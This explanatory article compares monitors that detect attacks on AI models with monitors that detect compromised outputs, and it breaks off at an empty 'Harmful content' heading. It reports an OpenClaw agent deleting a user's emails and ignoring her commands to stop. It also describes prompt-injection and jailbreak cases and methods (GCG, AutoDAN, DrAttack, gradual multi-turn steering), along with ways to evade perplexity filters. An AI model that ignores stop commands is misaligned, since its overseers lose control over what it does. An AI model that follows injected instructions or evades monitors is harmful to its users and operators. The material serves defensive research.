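# Detecting attacks on AI models and detecting compromised outputs

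## What is the difference between detecting an attack and detecting a bad output?

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Companies offer these models as chatbots, which answer questions, and as agents, which also take actions such as sending e-mail or editing files. People can manipulate a model into misbehaving, and models also make mistakes without being manipulated. The company or person running the model, called the operator, therefore often adds a monitor, which is a separate check that reads the model's input, output or internal activity and flags anything that looks wrong.

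A pressure monitor is designed to detect adversarial pressure, which is an attempt to make a model behave against its operator's or user's wishes, whether or not the attempt works. An outcome monitor is designed to detect a compromised output, which is an answer or action that is wrong or harmful, or that follows an attacker's instruction. Because attacks cause some compromised outputs, a good pressure monitor might substitute for an outcome monitor. How well it does so depends on how often attacks fail, how often outputs are compromised without an attack, and whether the monitor catches the attacks that compromise outputs.

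### Attacks, outcomes and the four cases

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give an answer that its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that a model processes, such as a web page or an e-mail. The model's user is usually the author of a jailbreak but the victim of a prompt injection. E-mail agents are an obvious target for prompt injection because anyone who knows the address can send them text. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) describes a contest in which researchers attacked a simulated e-mail assistant.

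Finding an injection in an e-mail does not show whether the agent obeyed it. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, call the presence of an injection and the success of an attack "distinct events". They count an injection as successful only if the response materially follows the attacker's instruction. A response that quotes, translates, warns about or refuses the instruction does not count.

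For jailbreaks, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of defences, write the same idea as a formula. The attacker has a harmful goal G and looks for a prompt P that maximises

Pr( JUDGE(R, G) = true ), where R is a response drawn from the model given P.

Models sample their responses at random, so the same attack prompt can succeed on one try and fail on the next. Whether an attack succeeded therefore depends on the response, and a monitor that reads only the prompt can at best estimate the chance of success.

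The judge in the formula is usually another program, and it makes mistakes. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) checked by hand 40 model responses that an automated evaluation had marked as harmful. Only 3 met a stricter standard of actionable harm. They therefore report their detection rates as attack prompts detected, not harmful outputs prevented.

An attack is present or absent and an output is compromised or sound, which gives four cases.

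| Case | Chatbot | Agent that reads e-mail |
|---|---|---|
| Attack that works | A user disguises a request for a poison recipe as a scene in a play, and the model writes out the recipe | An incoming message tells the agent to forward all invoices to a stranger, and the agent forwards them |
| Attack that fails | The user sends the same disguised request, and the model declines | The same message arrives, and the agent summarises it and forwards nothing |
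| Bad output without an attack | A user asks an honest question about a medicine and gets the wrong dose | The user asks the agent to tidy the inbox, and it deletes messages the user needed |
| Ordinary use | A user asks for a soup recipe and gets a sound one | The user asks for a summary of the day's mail and gets an accurate one |

These cases are all realistic. Gupta and Tembey's test collection includes a support ticket about employees who could not submit their travel expenses. The ticket contained a note with instructions to list administrator addresses instead of writing the requested summary. Qwen3.6, an open-weight model, followed the instructions and made up plausible addresses and default passwords.

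In a public challenge in 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval invited strangers to e-mail an assistant built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and try to make it leak a secret. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) reports that none of the 6,000 attempts succeeded. A pressure monitor with perfect recall would have raised about 6,000 alarms, even though no secret leaked.

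The result is weak evidence of how often attacks fail elsewhere. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, Irarrázaval notes that the attacks were mostly one-shot attempts, that a patient attacker who kept up a twenty-email exchange would be more dangerous, and that the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. Gupta and Tembey found that 800 of their 2,000 injections succeeded against Qwen3.6, but they had swapped in stronger attacks to raise the count, so that rate doesn't show how often attacks normally succeed either.

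OpenClaw also provides an example of a bad output without an attack. In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, had an OpenClaw agent connected to her inbox with instructions to ask before acting. According to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-written summary, the agent deleted hundreds of her emails and ignored her commands to stop. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) more cautiously describes an attempt to delete them. It also includes Yue's explanation that the agent lost the instruction during context compaction, in which the software shortens a long conversation to make room for more. A monitor looking for attacks would not have detected this failure, because there was no attack.

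### How to score a monitor

Most monitors score each request or response and flag those above a threshold the operator chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more of the target cases, meaning the attacks or bad outputs the monitor is meant to detect, but also flags more harmless ones. Recall is the share of target cases that the monitor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are target cases, and it depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common target cases are in the traffic.

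All of these change when the target changes. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of monitoring products, labels harmless questions benign even when they are wrapped in typical jailbreak language. Under that labelling, every dedicated jailbreak detector it tested had an average false-positive rate above 25% on such prompts. One product, Lakera Guard, detected 95.3% of jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless lookalikes. Many of those flags would be correct for someone who wanted to detect every prompt in jailbreak form, whatever it asked for.

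Researchers often summarise a monitor's performance by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking. Because AUROC averages over every possible threshold, it can be high even when the monitor is of little use at a threshold that keeps false alarms to a level an operator can tolerate. Tehabsim and colleagues tested one detector on twelve families of jailbreak against Llama-3. Its average AUROC was 0.962, but at a threshold that flagged about 1% of harmless prompts, it caught 17% of the attacks.

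A small change in the threshold can greatly change how many attacks a detector catches. For one family of attacks on the older Llama-2, the same detector caught 11% at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. The attack prompts' scores were clustered just below the first threshold, so lowering it slightly was enough to catch them all.

### A worked example

Suppose an operator handles 100,000 requests. Of these, 1,000 are attacks, and 200 of the attacks succeed. Another 100 requests produce bad outputs without any attack. The operator's pressure monitor flags 90% of failed attacks, 50% of successful ones and 1% of everything else. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any monitor of this type.

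| Case | Requests | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack that works | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| Attack that fails | 800 | 90% | 720 |
| Bad output without an attack | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| Ordinary use | 98,900 | 1% | 989 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 1,810 |

The monitor performs respectably as a detector of attacks. It catches 820 of 1,000, a recall of 82%, and 45% of its flags concern a real attack. It does less well at detecting compromised outputs. It flags 101 of the 300 compromised outputs (200 from attacks and 100 that occurred without one), a recall of 34%, and 5.6% of its 1,810 flags concern a compromised output. Someone who reviewed every flag would look at about 18 requests for each compromised output found and would miss the other 199.

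A monitor could plausibly do better on failed attacks than on successful ones, because a crude attack can be easy for the monitor to spot and easy for the model to refuse. Gupta and Tembey found that internal signs of an attack don't necessarily predict whether it will succeed.

Blocking every flagged request would stop 82% of the attacks in the example but only halve the number that succeed. Wang and colleagues distinguish the share of attacks that get past the defence from the attack success rate, which is the share of all attacks after which the output is compromised. Of the 1,000 attacks, 180 (18%) get past the monitor and 100 of those succeed, so the attack success rate is 10%. Without the monitor, it would have been 20%.

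The monitor's recall on attacks can improve without the monitor catching any more compromised outputs. If its developer raised the detection rate for failed attacks from 90% to 100%, recall on attacks would rise to 90%, but the monitor would still catch the same 101 compromised outputs, now among 1,890 flags. If the two detection rates were swapped instead, the monitor would catch 90% of successful attacks and 50% of failed ones. Its recall on attacks would drop to 58%, making it look much worse, but it would catch 181 of the 300 compromised outputs.

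Even a perfect pressure monitor, one that flagged all 1,000 attacks and nothing else, would catch only 200 of the 300 compromised outputs, and 800 of its 1,000 flags would be for attacks that failed.

The monitor's results also depend on how common attacks are. If attacks become ten times rarer, with 100 attempts and 20 successes, while the monitor and the 100 unprovoked bad outputs stay the same, recall on attacks remains 82%. But the share of flags that concern an attack falls from 45% to about 8%, because the monitor still flags roughly a thousand harmless requests. Recall on compromised outputs falls from 34% to 9%, because most bad outputs now have no attack behind them. An operator cannot work out either of the last two figures from a product's published detection rate.

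### The same problem in computer security

People working in computer security faced both parts of this problem a generation ago with intrusion detection systems, which are programs that monitor a network or a computer's logs for signs of a break-in.

The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the test's accuracy while forgetting how rare the thing it tests for is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) introduces it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Among a million people, 100 are ill and the test finds 99 of them, but it also gives a positive result to 9,999 healthy people. A person who tests positive therefore has about a 1% chance of being ill.

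Axelsson then applies Bayes' theorem to a small computer installation. With I for an intrusion and A for an alarm, the chance that an alarm is genuine is

P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) / ( P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I) ).

Axelsson's hypothetical installation produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records, so 2 in 100,000 records belong to an intrusion. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, its false-alarm rate must be as low as 1 in 100,000 for 66% of alarms to be genuine. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are genuine. The detection rate matters much less: cutting it from 100% to 70% at the lower false-alarm rate only reduces the share of genuine alarms from 66% to 58%. Axelsson's numbers are estimates, but the conclusion depends only on intrusions being rare. Axelsson expected a security officer who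 faced mostly false alarms to start ignoring all alarms.

An alarm can correctly report an attack and still be useless. Kruegel and Robertson, in *Alert Verification*, give the example of Code Red, a worm that exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. If Code Red attacks a Linux machine, a detector that raises an alarm has recognised a real attack, but the attack cannot work because the machine doesn't have the vulnerable software. Kruegel and Robertson propose checking after each alarm whether the attack succeeded, which they call alert verification. A program can do this by comparing the target's software with what the attack needs, or by looking for traces of a successful attack, such as a file that a worm copies onto the disk.

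Kruegel and Robertson built this verification into Snort, a widely used open-source detector. In a laboratory test, Snort alone raised 6,659 alarms, of which 24 concerned attacks that could succeed. With verification on, it reported only those 24. Kruegel and Robertson had planted the vulnerabilities and chosen the attacks, so the ratio is weak evidence about ordinary networks. In a second, more informative test, they left two deliberately vulnerable computers open to the internet for 14 days. Verification marked about 98% of the 164,415 alarms on the Linux machine as failed attacks, and over 99% of the 79,198 on the Windows machine. They checked the markings by hand and found no errors.

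Security specialists disagreed about whether an alarm is a false positive when the attack is real but the target is not vulnerable. *Announcement: Alert Verification for Snort* (Kruegel, 2003) presented its tool as a way to reduce false positives. Martin Roesch, Snort's developer, objected on a mailing list the next day that a detector has done its job if it reports a real attack, whether or not the target is vulnerable. Kruegel agreed in theory but answered that most people do not care why they spent time on an alarm that did not matter to them. Michael Stone, another subscriber, wrote, "I don't particularly care about attacks. I care about compromises."

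Randy Taylor, a former analyst, disagreed. He thought a failed attack was still worth knowing about, so a detector that missed one had made an error. Roesch's own list of cases had only a question mark for a missed failed attack. Both positions are reasonable, but they call for different monitors. Finding out who is probing a system requires detecting failed attacks, while protecting an inbox mostly requires detecting compromises.

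The analogy with language models is imperfect because a program can often look up whether a server runs the flawed software and has the patch, but there is no comparable list of the prompts a language model will obey. Verification therefore has to rely mostly on the model's response or action.

Kruegel, Robertson and Vigna (2004) point out in *Using Alert Verification to Identify Successful Intrusion Attempts* that alert verification cannot help with an intrusion the detector missed, because it starts from an alarm. The same limit applies to attacks on AI models. In the worked example, an operator who checked the outputs behind all 1,810 flags could confirm 101 compromised outputs and discard the rest of the alarms. The other 199 compromised outputs would go out unexamined, including 99 from requests that contained no attack.

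## How do monitors detect an attempt to manipulate a model?

The attacks a monitor misses depend largely on what it measures. Some pressure monitors examine the wording of a prompt, or how predictable that wording is to a language model. Others alter the prompt and measure how much the model's answer changes. Still others read the model's internal state or track it over a whole conversation.

Most monitors compute a score before the model answers. The outcome of an attack is still undecided at that point, so monitors designed this way also raise alarms about attacks that fail.

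| Type of monitor | What it measures | What it needs | If the attack fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Resemblance to known attack prompts | The text | Flags it anyway |
| Perplexity or entropy | How predictable the text is | A language model's token probabilities | Flags it anyway |
| Perturbation | How much the answer or internal state shifts when the prompt changes | Several runs of the model, sometimes its internals | Depends on what it compares |
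| Activations | The model's internal state as it reads | The model's internals | Usually flags it anyway |
| Conversation | Change from one message to the next | The earlier messages, sometimes the model's internals | Usually flags it anyway |

### Text classifiers trained on attack prompts

The most direct way to build a pressure monitor is to collect attack prompts and harmless prompts, label them, and train a classifier to separate them. The classifier is often a small language model that has been fine-tuned, or trained further, on the labelled prompts. Wang and colleagues give the example of Prompt Guard, an attack detector that Meta fine-tuned from a general-purpose model called mDeBERTa. The trained classifier scores each new prompt for comparison with the operator's threshold. It needs only the text, so it can protect a model that the operator rents from another company and cannot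 inspect.

The meaning of a classifier's score depends on its training labels. Many deployed classifiers learn from harm labels, such as "weapons" or "self-harm", which describe the content an attacker wants. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, labelled attacks by technique instead. They had 48 students attack an Italian language model and annotated the resulting 1,364 conversations with techniques such as role play, false claims of administrator rights and disguised spelling. They argue that harm labels are poorly suited to jailbreaks that take several messages, because the early messages steer the model without containing anything harmful.

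Technique labels can instead cause false positives. A classifier trained to recognise role play as an attack technique may flag the many role-play requests that have no harmful purpose. The dedicated jailbreak detectors in *BELLS-O* had this problem with harmless questions phrased in jailbreak language.

Classifiers also respond to formatting. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) rewrote 333 harmless prompts and 333 prompt injections in three ways: as a value in JSON, a format software tools often use to return results; embedded in other text; and with an official-sounding prefix. The rewrites mainly caused more false alarms on the harmless prompts, because the detectors had learned to associate certain surface features with attacks. This is a problem for monitors that protect agents, because agents routinely read harmless JSON.

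Monitors can also miss attacks that look harmless. Wang and colleagues mention DrAttack, which splits a harmful request into innocuous-looking pieces, so a prompt classifier has little to recognise.

### Perplexity and entropy

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity measures how badly the actual text surprised the model. For a prompt of T tokens x₁ to x_T, it is

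PP = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log p(x_t | earlier tokens) ).

If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20.

Entropy measures how unsure the model was before it saw the next token:

H_t = −Σ p(v | earlier tokens) × log p(v | earlier tokens), summed over every token v in the vocabulary.

After "The capital of France is", the model assigns nearly all the probability to one next word, so entropy is low. If the next word is "cheese", perplexity rises sharply, but the entropy at that position is the same as if the word had been "Paris".

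Perplexity filters date from 2023, when an attack called GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) became well known. GCG searches for a suffix, a string of tokens that makes the model comply when the attacker adds it to a harmful request. These suffixes are mostly gibberish, so their high perplexity makes them easy to catch. Wang and colleagues consider the early filters useful only against such unreadable suffixes.

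Newer attacks produce fluent text, which gives a perplexity filter little to detect. One version of AutoDAN builds its suffix one token at a time, choosing each token both to make the model comply and to keep the text readable. Averaging perplexity over the whole prompt makes the suffix even harder to detect. Lowering the filter's threshold would flag more harmless prompts, because typing errors, technical vocabulary and mixed languages also raise perplexity.

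Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, compared 1,012 prompts with suffixes from five kinds of attack, including GCG and AutoDAN, with 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to match the perplexities of the fluent attacks. Across six open-weight models, whole-prompt perplexity separated the two sets about as well as guessing, with an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.51. Because they matched the prompts on perplexity, this result doesn't show how perplexity filters perform on ordinary traffic, but it does show that an attacker who can match ordinary perplexity can evade them.

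A windowed filter scores a prompt by its most surprising stretch instead of its average surprise. It did better than averaging, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.91, but the best window length ranged from 1 to 15 tokens depending on the model.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues's own detector checks for a small, persistent rise in entropy. It uses a one-sided CUSUM (cumulative sum) test, a method that E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection.

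1. Compute the entropy at each token of the system prompt, which is the fixed set of instructions the operator gives the model. Take the median, μ, and a measure of spread, σ. The spread is 1.4826 times the median distance from μ.
2. For each token of the user's message, compute how far its entropy lies above or below the baseline: Z_t = (H_t − μ) / σ.
3. Keep a running total that can never fall below zero: W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + Z_t − k), starting from W_0 = 0. The constant k makes the test less sensitive, and the main experiments set it to 0.
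4. Raise an alarm when W_t reaches a threshold h.

Suppose four tokens have Z values of 2, −3, 1 and −2. The running total goes 2, 0, 1, 0, which doesn't trigger the alarm. Now suppose entropy stays half a unit above the baseline. No single token looks odd, but the total grows by 0.5 with each token. With a threshold of 43.9, which Alshaalan and Rodrigues use to illustrate the method on LLaMA-2-7B, the alarm goes off at the 88th token. The last point at which the total was zero gives an estimate of where the suffix began.

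On LLaMA-2-7B, the entropy detector had an AUROC of 0.88 and an F1 of 0.82, compared with an F1 of 0.74 for the best windowed filter. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are high. The entropy detector did at least as well as the filter on the other five models, though the two were practically tied on Vicuna-7B.

Accumulating the signal across tokens mattered more than using entropy. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues ran the same test on surprisal, which measures how improbable the model found each actual token, F1 rose to 0.87. Judging tokens one at a time gave 0.73 for surprisal and 0.70 for entropy. Perplexity is computed from average surprisal, so the case against it is a case against the averaging. They kept entropy because the system prompt provides a natural baseline for it.

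The detector scored lower on unfamiliar attacks. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the threshold without one type of attack and then tested on that type, average F1 fell to between 0.45 and 0.49, slightly below the windowed filter's. Part of the fall is probably because each type contributes only 100 to 312 attacks. If the harmless prompts stay the same, having fewer attacks lowers precision even for an equally good detector. AUROC, which does not depend on the ratio of attacks to harmless prompts, remained comparable to the windowed filter's.

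False alarms are a bigger obstacle to using this method alone. In a smaller test on LLaMA-2-7B, the threshold with the best F1 caught 84% of attacks but also flagged 29% of harmless prompts. At those rates, if one prompt in a hundred were an attack, only about 3% of flagged prompts would be attacks.

A first filter that uses little compute can tolerate more false alarms. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used their detector to decide which prompts to send to Llama Guard, a guard model (a separate model that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe). On a stream of 17,297 prompts, 724 of them attacks, this avoided 42% of the calls to the first version of Llama Guard with no loss of F1, at the most favourable of the thresholds with the same rounded F1. At the threshold with the strictly highest F1, it avoided 22%.

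Every method in this family needs token probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide. All of them would also flag a failed attack. Alshaalan and Rodrigues counted a prompt as adversarial if it had a suffix, whether or not the model complied. But a harmful request in plain words, without a suffix, would probably go undetected, because they found that its entropy resembles that of ordinary text.

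### Sensitivity to changes in the input

A suffix that an attacker has tuned token by token may stop working if a few characters change, but a model can usually still answer an ordinary question that contains a typo. SmoothLLM, a 2023 defence against jailbreaks, uses this difference. According to Wang and colleagues, it makes several copies of a prompt, randomly alters characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. A keyword check classifies each response as jailbroken or not, and a vote decides how to treat the original request. Later versions such as SemanticSmooth and JailGuard paraphrase or translate the prompt instead of altering characters.

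These methods examine the model's answers, so they are partly outcome monitors. If the model refuses the original prompt and every altered copy, the answers agree and there is no jailbroken response to vote on, so the methods would probably not detect the failed attack. They also require the model to generate several full responses for every prompt.

A monitor that measures the shift inside the model doesn't have to generate whole answers. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2026) does this for text classifiers, which assign labels such as "positive review" or "sports news" to text. An attacker changes a few words or letters so that the meaning stays the same to a person but the classifier gives the wrong label. GPS looks for such changes in four steps.

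1. Rank the words by importance. The best-performing ranking used gradients, which measure how strongly the classifier's loss, a measure of its error, responds to a small change in each word's internal representation.
2. Take the 20 most important words and mask them one at a time, replacing each with a blank token.
3. After each masking, measure how far the classifier's representation of the whole text has moved. If e is the original representation, a list of numbers, and e′ is the one with a word masked, the sensitivity is s = 1 − (e · e′) / (‖e‖ ‖e′‖). This is 0 if the two point in the same direction and grows as they diverge.
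4. Pass the importance and sensitivity scores, in the order of the words, to a small neural network that labels the text as altered or not.

Tuck and Verma expected altered text to be less stable because it tends to lie near a decision boundary, where a small change flips the classifier's answer. In one of their examples, an attack replaces "awful" with "terrible" in a sentence about a film. Masking "awful" in the original gives a sensitivity of 0.014, and masking "terrible" in the altered version gives 0.028.

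Across three datasets, three attacks and two classifiers, altered text was on average about 1.89 times as sensitive as ordinary text to masking words chosen by gradient ranking. Masking random words gave almost the same ratio, 1.88, so the instability seems to belong to the whole text and not just to the words the attacker changed. Gradient ranking still helped the detector. On film reviews altered by an attack called TextFooler, with a RoBERTa classifier, the detector's accuracy was 92% with gradient ranking and 85% with random words.

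Accuracy with gradient ranking averaged 88.5% over the 18 combinations of dataset, attack and classifier, but ranged from 75.5% to 96.8%. All five results below 85% involved BERT-Attack, which swaps words for others that fit the context. A detector trained on DeepWordBug, which misspells words, had an F1 of 0.94 on that attack but only 0.65 on BERT-Attack. In most other tests on a new attack, F1 fell much less, and some detectors did better on the new attack than on the one they had trained on.

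GPS needs access to the classifier's internals to compute gradients, plus one extra run for each masked word. Masking only 5 words preserved about 98% of the performance.

Tuck and Verma kept only alterations that fooled the classifier. Because every attack in their data succeeded, the results cannot show whether their method responds to tampering or to the classifier's mistakes. A failed alteration might leave the text nearly as unstable, and whether instability predicts ordinary errors is a separate question.

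### Probes and distances inside the model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations or the hidden state. A linear probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers. It multiplies each one by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))),

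where h is the hidden state, w the weights and b a constant. Training the probe requires labelled examples and access to the hidden states, but the model itself stays unchanged.

Probes require very little extra computation because they reuse what the model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) estimates that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, which is negligible compared with running the model. Its probes look for harmful content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons rather than attacks, but the same technique can produce either kind of monitor, depending on how the training data is labeled.

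*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) reports that Anthropic runs probes for prompt injection on tool outputs in many of its products. A tool output is whatever an agent gets back when it opens a file, fetches a web page or reads an e-mail. A flagged output typically goes to a slower second check, such as another language model, so a false alarm adds delay and expense even if it blocks nothing.

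One study tested probes on AgentDojo, a simulation in which agents handle banking, office work, Slack messages and travel bookings. A standard probe is trained to detect whether the agent has just read a tool output containing an injection. It therefore detects exposure to an attack, whether or not the agent obeys. With the main attack template, the six agents tested carried out the attacker's task in 9% to 30% of runs, so even a perfect exposure probe would raise about two to ten alarms about failed attacks for each alarm about a successful one.

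The standard probes had AUROCs of 0.97 or higher in the usual test but were far from perfect. Kale and Vishwanath found that a simple formula with no access to the model scored 0.96 to 0.98 in applications it had seen during training, using seven numbers about position and length in the conversation. In AgentDojo, injections arrive at predictable moments and make tool outputs longer, so a probe can score well by learning its position in the conversation.

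They then compared each attack with similar harmless cases and retrained the probe with two kinds of harmless example. One kind came from the same conversation without the injection. The other kept the attack's formatting but contained an innocent notice. The table gives the median percentage flagged across six models, at a threshold of 0.5.

| Test case | Should the probe flag it? | Standard probe | Retrained probe |
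|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's request in plain text | Yes | 98% | 96% |
| Same moment, no injection | No | 80% | 17% |
| Innocent notice in the attack's formatting | No | 98% | 11% |
| Harmless instruction to a human reader | No | 90% | 33% |

Most of the improvement came from the new training examples. Kale and Vishwanath also changed how they fitted the probe, but a probe fitted the new way on the old examples still flagged 59% of the cases with no injection and 95% of the innocent notices. The new examples also improved a filter that reads only text.

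Because a threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary, the retrained probe was also tested at a threshold that flagged 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications. At that threshold, it caught a median of 95% of the attacks that fooled the agent. In applications it had never seen, the figure was 82%, and performance varied widely between models. These figures measure recall on successful attacks, which few evaluations of pressure monitors report, but the probe may catch most failed attacks too. The same may be true of PIShield and Attention Tracker, which use other internal signals to look for injected instructions.

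Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found another kind of shortcut. Researchers often combine existing datasets to make training data, and some of these datasets contain only attacks while others contain only harmless text. A probe can then score well by recognising which dataset a text came from. Of the 17 datasets in Fomin's evaluation, 11 contained only one class, and a classifier could identify the dataset from the raw activations 89% of the time.

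Fomin therefore trained probes on all the datasets but one and tested them on the one left out. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 in the usual test to 0.912. Accuracy on unfamiliar data also depended heavily on which token the probe read. On attacks from LLMail-Inject, Microsoft's e-mail contest, it was 71% with the last token of the user's message and 29% with the final token before the model's reply. At equal false-positive rates, probes still did better than Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard on indirect injections and attacks on agents, so the finding is more a reason to distrust scores near 1.0 than to prefer text classifiers.

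Some activation monitors avoid the need for labelled attacks by learning what normal looks like and flagging departures from it. They collect hidden states from harmless prompts, compute the average μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the states vary in each direction, and measure the Mahalanobis distance of a new state h:

d(h) = √( (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) ).

The formula effectively measures distance in standard deviations. Suppose harmless prompts vary with a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along another, and the two directions are uncorrelated. If one prompt lies 5 units from the average along the first direction and another lies 5 units away along the second, their ordinary distance from the average is the same. But the formula gives the first prompt a distance of 0.5, which is unremarkable, and the second a distance of 5, which is very unusual.

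The method predates chatbots. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) credits Lee and colleagues with the standard version, which combines the distances from several layers into one score. It also lists later uses on language models, including detecting made-up answers. *TrajGuard* (2026) computes two distances, one from harmless examples and one from malicious ones, so it does need attack data. It also works while the model is writing its answer, when the hidden state can reflect the response as well as the prompt.

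*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) tracks a prompt's rank-based distance from harmless prompts through the model's layers. This distance stays small across all layers for harmless prompts but fluctuates for jailbreaks. The paper attributes the fluctuation to jailbreaks looking malicious in the middle layers and drifting towards compliance in the deeper ones.

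A monitor that measures only the prompt's distance from a set of reference prompts would flag a failed attack as readily as a successful one. It would also flag a harmless prompt unlike any in the set. If the reference prompts are all short English questions, a long question in Finnish may look like an attack.

### Attacks spread over a conversation

Some jailbreaks take many messages. The attacker begins with innocent questions, moves gradually towards the forbidden subject and asks for the harmful material only near the end. Each message can look acceptable to a monitor that reads it without the rest of the conversation.

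Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, proposes measuring how far the model's activations travel along the way. After each user message, the monitor runs the model on the conversation so far and records the hidden state at the last token. With v₁ to v_T as the recorded states, the total distance travelled is

C = ‖v₂ − v₁‖ + ‖v₃ − v₂‖ + … + ‖v_T − v_{T−1}‖.

Kulkarni reasons that an attacker has to take the model through several stages, such as building trust and changing the subject, and that each change moves the hidden state. Kulkarni calls the resulting long path "adversarial restlessness". The monitor measures the path's total length, the size of the latest step, its change from the previous step, the average step size, and the cosine similarity of the last two states. A classifier uses these five numbers and the current hidden state to score each turn. The monitor flags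 the conversation if any turn scores above 0.5.

Adding the five numbers raised the detection rate on Gemma 3 27B from 76.2% to 93.8% in a test on 797 conversations written by another language model, with false alarms on 3.5% of harmless conversations. Distance alone is much less useful. In a broader test, a simple threshold on total distance caught 99% to 100% of attacks but also flagged 29% to 62% of harmless conversations, depending on the model, because long conversations that wander between topics also accumulate a large distance.

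Labelling each turn separately greatly reduced false alarms. Each turn in Kulkarni's artificial conversations is labelled benign, pivoting (steering towards the harmful request) or adversarial. With these labels, the monitor caught 96% to 98% of attacks and flagged 0.5% to 2% of harmless conversations. When Kulkarni replaced them with a single label for the whole conversation, the monitor caught every attack but flagged 50% to 59% of harmless conversations. The single label probably caused more false alarms because attack conversations open with ordinary questions, which the monitor then learned to treat as attacks.

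The monitors did worse on real conversations. One trained only on artificial conversations flagged 99.1% of harmless chats from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots. After Kulkarni added some of these chats and a set of scripted attacks to the training data, the best monitor, on Qwen 2.5 32B, caught 89.4% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 2.4%. But only 166 of the 963 attack conversations in that test came from real users, and the monitors for the four models caught just 52% to 58% of those.

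The labels for the real chats came from a moderation tool that flags harmful messages, so the monitor had to detect harmful content in those chats but gradual steering in the artificial data. This difference may explain some of the gap. Each monitor also works only with the model it was trained on. One that used only the five movement numbers had an average F1 of about 0.5 when Kulkarni applied it to another model.

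Flagging a conversation whenever a single turn looks suspicious raises more false alarms, because every harmless turn is another chance to make a mistake. In Kulkarni's comparison, Prompt Guard flagged 3.5% of harmless turns but 16.1% of harmless conversations. Giving the detector more context can reduce these false alarms. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026), a detector that scored each message by itself flagged 51% of harmless conversations. When it also had the user's earlier messages, it flagged 22% and missed slightly fewer attacks.

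A monitor can detect jailbreaks that unfold over several turns using only the conversation's text. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, trained a classifier that condenses each turn into a compact representation and looks for patterns across turns. On 14,038 conversations, it had an F1 of 0.94, which was 0.07 above Claude Opus 4.7, the best alternative they tried, with half the false-positive rate. Kulkarni argues that activations reveal steering that is invisible in the text, and the commercial text tools in Kulkarni's comparison performed badly. But unlike Kulkarni's monitor, those tools had not been trained on the kind of conversation used in the test. Hu and colleagues' result suggests that a text classifier with suitable training could perform much closer to Kulkarni's monitor, though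 nobody has tested their classifier and Kulkarni's monitor on the same conversations.

The main benefit of monitoring a whole conversation is catching an attack early. Kulkarni's monitors flagged only 22% to 26% of the original artificial attacks before the first openly adversarial turn. In conversations with a longer steering phase, averaging nearly seven turns, they flagged 66% to 83% in time. The model has not yet received the harmful request at that point, so the monitor cannot determine whether the model would comply. The training labels do not distinguish compliance from refusal either. In one of Kulkarni's sample conversations, the first turn labelled adversarial is the assistant's refusal to explain how to get around a security system.

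## How do monitors detect that an output is wrong or harmful?

An outcome monitor checks what the model produced. It may look for harmful content, such as a working poison recipe, or for errors, such as an incorrect dose. If the model is an agent, the monitor may also look for actions the user did not ask for.

A check for one kind of fault, such as harmful content, usually misses others, such as factual errors or unwanted actions. A classifier trained on dangerous content isn't trained to flag a wrong dose, and a fact check would find no error in a poison recipe that works. The checks also need different information. A monitor can often detect harmful content from the response alone, but finding a factual error requires something to compare the answer with, and finding an unwanted action requires information about what the user wanted.

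### Harmful content

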